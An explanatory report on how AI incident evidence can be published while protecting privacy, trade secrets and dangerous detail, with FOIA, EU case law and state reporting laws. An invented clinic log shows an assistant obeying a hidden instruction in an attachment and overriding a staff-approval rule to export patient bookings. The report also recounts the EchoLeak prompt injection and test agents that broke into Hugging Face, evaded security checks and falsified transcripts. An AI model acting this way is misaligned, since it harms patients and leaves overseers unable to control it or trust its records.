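# Publishing AI incident evidence while protecting privacy, trade secrets and dangerous information

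## What AI incident evidence contains and who could be harmed by publishing it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Incident evidence consists of the records these events tend to leave behind, such as reports, conversations, prompts and network activity logs. Engineers at other companies could use these records to prevent a repeat, and victims may need them to hold someone responsible. But the same file can contain a patient's diagnosis, a working method of attack and a company's secret formula. In July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the pressure on OpenAI for a fuller account.

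Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them. According to the comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the public AI Incident Database does too, but the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has already happened. The difference matters for publication because a near miss can expose the same fault as an accident, often without an injured person whose privacy is at stake.

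### Four kinds of record

An incident report is written after the event and is limited to what its writer knew and chose to include. The European Commission's draft template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, covers the dates, the exact product and software version, what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The OECD's framework covers more of the setting, such as how much autonomy the system had and whether several systems interacted. News summaries rarely give a version number, and without one nobody can tell whether two incidents involve the same system.

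The other three kinds are usually transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run or conversation. It includes the inputs, outputs and tool calls (the commands a model uses to operate other software). It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, if the developer keeps that text.

A record of a user's conversation shows what was said and in what order. A summary such as "The chatbot gave dangerous advice" doesn't show whether the user asked for that advice outright, whether it emerged gradually over weeks, or whether the system had refused earlier. But the user's side of the conversation explains only some failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors (training, design, the operator's standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information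 supplied) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly). According to the paper, user prompts help explain only contextual factors, while reasoning text, the model's actions, and the log's timestamps and identifiers help explain all three.

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red-team transcript shows the exact input that worked and how the system responded. Summaries can leave out the detail needed to explain a failure, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden text as malicious or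 had recognised it and complied anyway. These two failures probably need different fixes.

An evaluation log is the transcript of a test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs of 13 models on a simulated airline help desk and found that 25 of its 50 tasks were faulty. On average, the models had passed 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks the figure was 40.0%, which implies that the models had almost never passed a faulty task on all five attempts. Logs have also exposed an error that can inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a ready-made agent distributed with the same family of tests had real test examples in its prompt, a leak that accuracy figures had not revealed. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar airline scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four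 times as likely to break company policy when a simulated customer pressed for an exception.

Transcripts can also mislead, because the chain of thought does not always match the process that produced an action, and an agent with enough access can tamper with its own record. In the OpenAI case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside AI model evaluator METR, found small falsified passages in about 7% of transcripts.

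### The interests against publication

Researchers have measured the risk to users' privacy better than the other risks. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports it in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations in another collection, and in more than half of conversations about mental health. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a classifier detected explicit health information in about 21% of roughly 179,000 conversations. These figures describe ordinary use. Conversations that become incident evidence probably contain more personal information, because many of the worst harms arise in conversations about illness or distress, where people disclose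 most. More than 80% of respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and below phone calls.

Organisations that an AI system has harmed also have reasons to object to publication. They may lose customers, and a detailed log can help the next intruder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators of a compromised agent need, including full message histories, memory contents and the authentication tokens behind each tool. The paper also warns that an attacker could target a company because it has a duty to report, then collect its confidential information from the report.

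Dangerous technical detail is information that would help a reader cause a similar incident, such as the wording of a successful attack or the location of an unrepaired flaw. Evaluation logs pose a milder risk because they can reveal a test's tasks and answers. Later models may then learn these in training or look them up during the test, making the results unreliable.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes steps to keep secret. A training method or a pricing formula can qualify because a competitor who read it could copy it. The fact that an alarm rang for five days and nobody looked is embarrassing but not a trade secret, and such facts are often the most useful in an incident file. Disclosing one might lose the company contracts or lead to lawsuits, but that damage comes from the company's own conduct, not from a competitor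 gaining know-how.

Some material is both commercially sensitive and revealing about a system's failures. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning text "for IP reasons". Reasoning text could plausibly help a rival train a competing model, which would be a real business loss, but it is also where a system's worst decisions are easiest to see. An outsider who cannot read the withheld passages cannot tell whether a company cut them to protect its business or to hide those decisions. Dismissing every claim of secrecy is also risky, because companies that fear exposure may stop reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues point to this effect in efforts to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

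### An invented transcript

The excerpt below is invented. An AI assistant that manages bookings for a clinic leaks patient data.

| Line | Invented log entry | Interest it touches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02. Operator's instructions: "Manage bookings for Alder Street Clinic. Staff must approve any transfer of patient data. Rank free slots by 0.6 × no-show risk + 0.4 × fee." | Clinic's identity; trade secret (the formula) |
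| 2 | 09:14:10. Patient's request: "Please move my visit to today. My new lithium dose is making me shake. Dana Whitlow." | User's privacy |
| 3 | 09:14:31. Text found in an attached file: [exact wording of a hidden instruction to email the week's bookings to an outside address] | Dangerous technical detail |
| 4 | 09:14:38. Chain of thought: "File wants the bookings list. Staff should approve. Waiting would delay an urgent patient. Send." | Possible trade secret; embarrassment |
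| 5 | 09:14:40. Command: export 212 bookings from server bk-02 with access key 7Q4-KX; send. | Clinic's security |
| 6 | 09:15:05. Monitor: high-severity alert. Closed automatically at 18:00, unopened. | Embarrassment only |

Redaction, the removal or masking of parts of a document before others see it, removes more useful evidence from some lines than from others. If only the ranking formula and the clinic's name are removed from line 1, an investigator still learns that the assistant had a rule about staff approval. If the whole line is deleted, nobody can tell whether the assistant broke a rule or never had one. In Dana's request, the placeholders "[name]" and "[urgent medical reason]" protect the patient and keep the urgency, which matters in line 4. Removing the server name and access key loses almost no useful evidence, because the investigator still sees that the assistant could export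 212 bookings without anyone's consent.

The hidden instruction is a harder case. The description "hidden instruction in an attached file" is enough for other developers to start screening attachments for invisible text, but without the exact wording they cannot test whether their own systems would have obeyed it. Removing the reasoning in line 4 does the most damage to the inquiry because, as with EchoLeak, readers cannot tell whether the assistant overlooked the approval rule or overrode it. A paraphrase ("noted the rule, set it aside to avoid delay") would preserve most of the lesson, provided readers trust whoever wrote it. Cutting the unopened alert protects only the reputation of whoever ran the monitor. Without it, readers might conclude that the clinic needs a monitor, when it needs somebody to watch the one it has.

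Masking individual entries also does not necessarily stop people from inferring private information from the file as a whole. After Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, a language model could still often infer a user's country and gender from the rest.

### Forms of release

The holder of such a file has six broad options:

- Full publication: anyone can read the complete record.
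- Redacted publication: anyone can read a version with parts removed or masked.
- A public summary or statistics: readers get an account of the event, or counts across many events, without the underlying records.
- Vetted access: approved outsiders read unpublished evidence under agreed conditions.
- A confidential report to an authority: a regulator or similar body receives the evidence and keeps it from the public.
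- No release: the evidence stays with the company, or the company deletes it.

Confidentiality can also apply to the person who reports. In confidential reporting, the recipient may know who reported but must not reveal it, while in anonymous reporting even the recipient does not know who reported.

A publication regime (the rules for who sees which evidence, in what form and when) can combine several of these options. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in incident reports and have developers keep complete ones for investigators. Kirgis and colleagues similarly propose combining anonymisation with restricted access for evaluation logs. Timing can also vary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argues that a narrow first inquiry could give the public basic facts while a full one takes weeks or months.

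Even statistics, which seem the safest evidence to publish, can reveal confidential information. Suppose a regulator publishes a category of incident only once it has five reports. A company could file four false reports, and if the category then appears, it would know that someone else had reported such an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of attacks like this, which combine planted reports with published totals to expose a competitor's case. Broader categories make these attacks harder, but they also hide differences between incidents that engineers need to see.

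Incident evidence can be deleted before anyone decides how to release it. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Short retention protects users, but it can also destroy evidence of a fault that takes months to surface.

### Learning and accountability

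Safety learning means that people change how they build, test or run systems because of what they learned from an incident. Accountability means that someone answers for the harm through a penalty, compensation or an order to fix the problem. The two can require different parts of the same file. A developer elsewhere who wants to avoid a leak like the clinic's needs the hidden instruction, the reasoning and the fact that nobody opened the alert, but not the clinic's name. To hold someone accountable, the 212 patients need the clinic's name, the date and the identity of whoever was supposed to be watching. They don't need the attacker's wording.

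The purposes also affect whether anyone receives the evidence. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and observe that systems with both goals are rare, because the goals often favour opposite designs. For example, staff will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest building separate systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise proposes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting side by side. But if only a small group sees the full details, the public has to trust that group to act on them, so Ezell and colleagues want some partial release or regular reporting of trends alongside private investigation.

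Several kinds of evidence bear on which form of release best supports learning about safety. Laws and court rulings establish what an authority must disclose or may withhold, but they don't prove that anyone learned from the rules. Aviation, health care and road transport have run reporting systems for years, and their records can show how people respond to legal protection or publicity, though those effects are difficult to separate from other changes in the same industries. Tests of redaction measure what a capable attacker can recover, but not how often anyone tries. Studies of dangerous disclosures can trace how attackers and defenders used published details in the past, when both worked more slowly than they do with AI. The AI incidents of 2026 are the most directly relevant evidence, but they are few, and outsiders see mostly what the companies chose to release. Court disputes over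 user conversations show how judges weigh privacy against a party's need for proof, but these cases concern liability and are rarely about preventing future incidents.

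## What access-to-documents law makes public and what it withholds

Access-to-documents laws let people request records from public bodies. The main federal one in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the main one for European Union institutions is Regulation 1049/2001. Neither law applies to private companies. People therefore can't use these laws to request an AI lab's transcripts until a public authority obtains them, for example when the lab files an incident report or an inspector takes copies.

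Regulation 1049/2001 covers every document that an EU institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber) of 5 February 2018* (2018). This includes documents written by an AI lab once an institution has received them. If a regulator only reads logs on the lab's own computers, the public can probably request only the regulator's notes. When logs are in a database, an institution may also argue that it would have to create the requested document. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber) of 22 January 2025* (2025), in a dispute about customs decisions, dealt with what counts as a "document" and when retrieving one takes a "substantial investment".

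Both laws also cover only their own level of government. US states and EU member countries apply their own access laws to their regulators, and California has exempted AI incident reports from its law.

### From request to lawsuit

A dispute over a drug trial shows how an EU request proceeds. On 29 July 2015 a pharmaceutical company asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the main clinical study of Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. EMA identified the report and consulted PTC, as the regulation provides for documents from outside parties. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret and refused to single out particular passages. On 25 November EMA decided to release it with its own redactions. According to the EU General Court, EMA removed batch numbers, equipment, some laboratory methods, references to discussions with the US drug regulator, and dates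 that could identify patients. PTC sued two weeks later. A judge suspended the release during the case, and the last appeal ended in January 2020, four and a half years after the request.

A requester who receives too little can also object, first by asking the same body to reconsider and then by suing in the General Court. When a man asked EMA for documents about BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, EMA released more text after he asked it to reconsider. During his lawsuit, he came across some of the still-redacted data online. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2025), EMA had already released that material to another requester and had to correct its decision.

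In the United States, agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request, but they often take much longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, when the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. A requester can appeal a refusal within the agency and then sue, or sue directly if the agency misses its deadline. In court, the agency typically supplies a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record and names the exemption without revealing the contents. The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

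A 2026 case tested how FOIA applies to records on AI evaluation. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and it then went to court (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first responded quickly, in September, with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text and the identity of its "trusted partners". On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information also reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on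 AI Testing Framework*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. These cover classified national security information, material that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. None of them depends on a company's wish for secrecy, so an agency that handles an AI incident within a classified programme could refuse to release the file even when the lab has no objection. However, the Protect Democracy request concerned the rules for testing models, and the government might have a weaker case for withholding a record of a particular failure.

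### Business secrets and personal privacy in the United States

A lab that wants its incident file kept secret would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". A company counts as a person, but an agency's own findings generally fall outside the exemption unless they repeat what the company supplied. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, courts have used two definitions of a trade secret. The narrower one, which a federal appeals court in Washington adopted in 1983, ties the secret to the process of making a product. A company that meets neither definition can still argue that its information is confidential, and most of the litigation has been about the word "confidential".

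For decades courts followed a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks*. Business information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would probably cause the company "substantial" competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the federal food-assistance programme. According to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), the trial court accepted that release would probably do some commercial harm, but ordered the government to release the figures because the evidence did not show that the harm would be substantial. A grocers' trade association appealed after the department chose not to.

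The association won. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the holding that information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The words "at least" leave open whether the assurance is required. More importantly, the court looked at how the owner treats the information, whereas the old test looked at the effects of disclosure. A lab that keeps all its logs private and gets a promise of secrecy from the agency could therefore describe nearly every line of an incident file as confidential, including the alert nobody opened in the clinic example.

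The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 may limit that result. It allows agencies to withhold exempt information only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. *Argus Leader*, decided three years later, did not settle how this rule affects Exemption 4. The Second Circuit was the first appeals court to take up the question, in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Seife had requested documents that the drug company Sarepta submitted for approval of a medicine, and the Food and Drug Administration produced more than 45,000 pages, some with redactions. As Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022) explains, the court required a showing of competitive harm, though not substantial harm. It upheld the redactions.

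Facts about an incident that merely embarrass a company, such as an ignored alarm, may not meet the *Seife* test for withholding. This is not settled, because a company could reply that bad publicity drives customers to its rivals, and other appeals courts need not follow the Second Circuit. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* argues that *Argus Leader* made it easier for firms to hide health risks, environmental harm and failures of oversight, and treats two appeals-court decisions as a way to limit the damage.

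A reasonable argument for the *Argus Leader* approach is that companies take a risk when they volunteer incident reports, so an agency that can promise secrecy may receive more of them. The argument is weaker where the law compels companies to report, although a company that fears publicity may still write as little as it can. In any case, Exemption 4 contains no test of public benefit, so a requester would not win solely by proving that releasing a confidential log would prevent the next accident.

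Exemption 6 covers personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". It protects individuals, so a company cannot use it to protect its reputation. Courts weigh the person's privacy against the public interest in release, which they define narrowly as learning what the government is doing. A patient's conversation with a private clinic's AI assistant reveals almost nothing about the government, so an agency could easily justify removing the patient's name and diagnosis.

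### How EU courts treat commercial secrets

Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 lists the EU's exceptions to public access. Under Article 4(1), an institution must refuse access if release would undermine public security or a person's privacy, among other interests. Article 4(2) protects commercial interests and the purpose of investigations, but an institution must still release the material if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". Article 4(3) protects an institution's decision-making. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution releases the rest.

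PTC argued that a clinical study deserved a general presumption of confidentiality, which would have spared EMA from checking the report passage by passage. MSD Animal Health made the same argument about toxicology reports for a veterinary medicine. The Court of Justice rejected this argument on appeal in January 2020. Institutions may apply such presumptions to some categories of document but never have to. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a company that objects must explain, before the agency decides, the nature, purpose and scope of the data and how release would concretely harm the company. PTC submitted witness statements after EMA's decision, and the court upheld the finding that they came too late.

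An AI lab should therefore not be able to withhold a whole transcript by stamping it "confidential", though it may succeed with a specific objection to a line that contains a proprietary formula. This also gives the public a better record, since the agency has to justify each cut. But PTC complained about the burden of redacting line by line, and an agent's log can be far longer than a clinical report.

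The companies lost those cases partly because they never gave adequate explanations. In the vaccine case EMA did give one, and the requester lost. The redacted passages contained numerical test results and the settings BioNTech had used to obtain them. EMA argued that competitors could use these to save research effort, and in November 2025 the General Court agreed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, but nobody has to quantify it. The requester argued that vaccine safety was an overriding public interest. The judges accepted that safety mattered to the public but found that he had not shown what these numbers would add, since EMA had already published its conclusions and much of the data. An appeal is pending, according to Chambers' *EU General Court*.

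This test is hard for anyone seeking incident evidence to meet, because they have to explain why disclosing a passage they haven't read would serve safety. An engineer requesting a log might manage this by arguing that only the reasoning text can show which of two possible causes was responsible. A general appeal to AI safety would probably fail, as the general appeal to health did.

The closest EU case to an AI incident file concerns iBorderCtrl, a research project that received €4.5 million of EU money to develop a video "lie detector" for travellers. Patrick Breyer, a digital rights activist and later a member of the European Parliament, requested the project's documents in November 2018 from the Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant. The result changed at each level:

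- **The agency, January 2019.** REA released one document in full and another in part, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU*, a statement by the free-expression organisation. It refused many others to protect the companies' commercial interests.
- **The General Court, December 2021.** The judges found that REA had not ruled on the documents about the project's authorisation and had wrongly withheld general discussion of such technology. They allowed it to withhold legal and ethical assessments specific to iBorderCtrl and the project's technical solutions. REA then released many more documents, with considerable redactions.
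- **The Court of Justice, September 2023.** The court dismissed Breyer's appeal, so he got no further access, although it found errors in the lower court's reasoning.

The material that stayed secret is discouragingly close to what an engineer would ask for to avoid another system's mistakes. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* lists the treatment of false positives and false negatives, the risk of stigmatising groups, and progress reports on foreseen and unforeseen project risks. Breyer is the losing party and a critic of the technology, but he identifies the documents individually.

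Some of the reasoning helps future requesters. The General Court treated the companies' confidentiality labels as an indication that the contents were sensitive, but REA still had a duty to check, as the Court of Justice of the European Union notes in its summary. On appeal, the judges corrected two arguments against an overriding public interest. As the law firm De Bandt explains in *Breyer Case*, EU bodies' right to see results in confidence does not satisfy the public's interest in seeing them, and a duty to respect fundamental rights does not prove that a project respects them. The court treated both errors as side points that did not change the outcome. De Bandt calls the ruling a "first step" towards recognising an overriding public interest, which seems fair, although the requester gained no further access to the documents.

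iBorderCtrl was also a research project, and nobody had deployed it at a border. ARTICLE 19 criticises the courts for accepting that the public could wait for the results. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a deployed system that has already hurt someone, because there is no later stage to wait for.

The released copy of the project's communications plan had a faulty redaction. Someone reconstructed the hidden text, and Patrick Breyer published the full version before the judgment. By his account, the text showed that the consortium planned to encourage legal reforms that would permit its technology at borders. This was politically awkward, but it doesn't look like know-how that a competitor could copy. The General Court did not count the publication against his case, but it made him pay the costs he had unreasonably caused REA.

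In all these cases, the judges decided whether an agency may or must release documents. They did not ask whether patients or travellers became safer afterwards. The Translarna request came from another drug company, which the law did not require to state its purpose. Denmark's forced release of aviation reports is more relevant to how disclosure affects safety reporting.

### A person's right to an explanation

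EU data protection law gives individuals a narrower right that does apply to private companies. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her credit insufficient. She wanted to know how the company had reached that result, but Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* that the explanation given to a person must let them understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

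A company that claims secrecy has to give the allegedly protected information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that a threat to a trade secret can count against access but does not exclude it in principle. This procedure avoids a problem that outsiders face with company redactions, because someone other than the company reads the withheld text and judges whether it really is a secret.

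But only the person affected by the automated decision has this right. In the clinic example, Dana might be entitled to learn how the assistant ranked appointment slots, if the ranking significantly affected her care. She couldn't use this right to obtain the attack log or the other 211 bookings, and an engineer at another company couldn't use it at all.

### One incident file under both laws

Suppose the developer of the clinic's assistant gives the full transcript to a US federal agency and to the European Commission. Both promise to treat it as confidential, and each adds its own analysis. A safety researcher requests both files after the investigations close. The table shows the likely outcomes if no special reporting law applies.

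| Item in the file | US: FOIA | EU: Regulation 1049/2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's name and medication | Secret under Exemption 6 | Secret under the privacy exception |
| Formula for ranking slots | Secret under Exemption 4 | Secret if the developer explains the commercial harm |
| Exact wording of the hidden instruction | Uncertain; no general exemption for dangerous detail | Secret if release would undermine public security |
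| Chain of thought | Probably secret if the developer normally keeps such text private and can point to competitive harm | Depends on the developer's explanation for that passage |
| Unopened alert | Confidential under *Argus Leader*; probably public if the court follows *Seife* | Probably public unless the developer shows concrete harm |
| Authority's final analysis | Mostly public, except where it repeats protected information | Mostly public, with the same exception |

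Both systems would protect personal details and the ranking formula, and the researcher loses little without them. The laws differ more over the attacker's wording. Article 4(1) protects public security outright, so the Commission could withhold a working attack without weighing the benefits of release. FOIA has no equivalent for ordinary unclassified records. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold data and maps about stored explosives. An agency with the clinic file would need another ground, such as classification, a separate secrecy statute or an exemption for law-enforcement records. It could also try Exemption 4, but it isn't obvious that an attacker's message is the developer's commercial information.

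For the chain of thought, US and EU law differ mostly in what each side has to prove. The US agency can rely on the developer's habit of keeping reasoning text private and on its own promise of secrecy. It must also foresee some competitive harm, which is plausible for thousands of pages of reasoning that a rival could train on but much less so for the assistant's four short sentences about the bookings list. A promise of secrecy from the Commission would carry less weight, because the Commission must examine the text even if it is labelled confidential. The researcher could also argue that an overriding public interest justifies release, because only this passage can show why the assistant broke the approval rule. That argument is more specific than those that failed in the vaccine and iBorderCtrl cases, but no judgment discussed here ordered release on this basis.

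Whether a US agency could withhold the unopened alert depends on which precedent the court follows. Under *Argus Leader* alone, the developer's secrecy and the agency's promise of confidentiality would be enough. If the court also requires competitive harm, the agency would struggle to identify any. In the EU, PTC's defeat suggests that a vague claim about reputation would fail, but the iBorderCtrl rulings support withholding the alert if the developer can present its monitoring arrangements as part of its technology.

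The result also depends on when the researcher asks. During an investigation, the Commission could invoke the exception for investigations and might be able to presume the documents confidential without examining each one. The EU General Court observed that the cases recognising this presumption had all concerned files in ongoing proceedings. A US agency could withhold drafts and internal recommendations under Exemption 5, but courts require more than a general fear that release would inhibit staff. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a requirement that release would "actually impede" the agency's deliberations in the specific context.

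Even a successful request may come too late to prevent similar incidents. The Translarna and iBorderCtrl disputes each took four to five years from request to final judgment, and in that time a developer would probably replace the clinic's assistant several times. Other developers need to know within days that attachments can carry hidden instructions. An access request is more useful for checking later whether the authority received that warning and what it did with it.

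## What AI incident-reporting laws keep confidential

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents mostly treat secrecy as the default, unlike access-to-documents laws, which give people a right to see files, subject to listed exceptions. California, New York and Illinois require some developers to report the most serious incidents to a state agency, and exempt those reports from public records requests. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports, and officials who receive them must protect trade secrets and security.

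### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, they must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
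- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of the developer's or user's control.

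This definition leaves out most incidents that a safety engineer would want to study. The clinic leak would not count, even if a frontier model ran the assistant. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone gets hurt or it leads to catastrophic harm. A near miss can count only under the deception category.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the state's reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. The law does not require logs, prompts or reasoning text. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office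 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from these large developers, but not from smaller ones, which must still report incidents.

The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law does not require them to weigh what the recipient could learn. The public cannot obtain the reports under the California Public Records Act. This exemption has no expiry date and also covers the internal-use summaries and employees' reports of wrongdoing, but it does not stop a developer from publishing its own account.

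SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see whether a company claims a commercial or a security reason. The rule does not produce redacted incident reports, because developers do not have to publish incident reports.

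The Office of Emergency Services must also write an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models this large, so the office may struggle to describe a single incident without revealing which company was involved, and the first report could contain very little.

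### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four-part definition of an incident. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither law is in force yet.

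| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after facts support a reasonable belief |
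| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Others who may receive a report | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Public records request | Exempt | Exempt, including after transfer | Exempt |
| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
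| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The deadlines also start at different points. A California developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it decides that the event meets the definition. In the other two states, the deadline starts running once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay. But reports in those states can contain just as little information as California's.

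New York gives its agency more freedom to share what it receives than California and Illinois do. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the office may send other government bodies incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks. The other two states' sharing clauses do not mention those summaries. New York's office "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while officials in the other two states must consider them.

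Illinois adds a form of vetted access. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and show it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. Developers can forbid the auditor to copy materials or take notes, and can require it to work on their premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, they must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, so an auditor could plausibly examine how it handled one. The act also lets the developer redact the copy it gives the state, so a private auditor may see more than the agency does.

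### Whether the Hugging Face breach required a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say that the state laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Only California's law was in force in July, but all three use identical definitions, so the argument will also apply in New York and Illinois from January.

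They first rule out the three categories that depend on physical injury or catastrophic harm, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. This follows from the text. That leaves the deception category, and the incident must meet every condition in it.

Arnold and Llerena thought it possible that the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes the deception condition easier to satisfy. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. Evasion is not always deception, but the falsified passages that METR found in some transcripts look closer to it.

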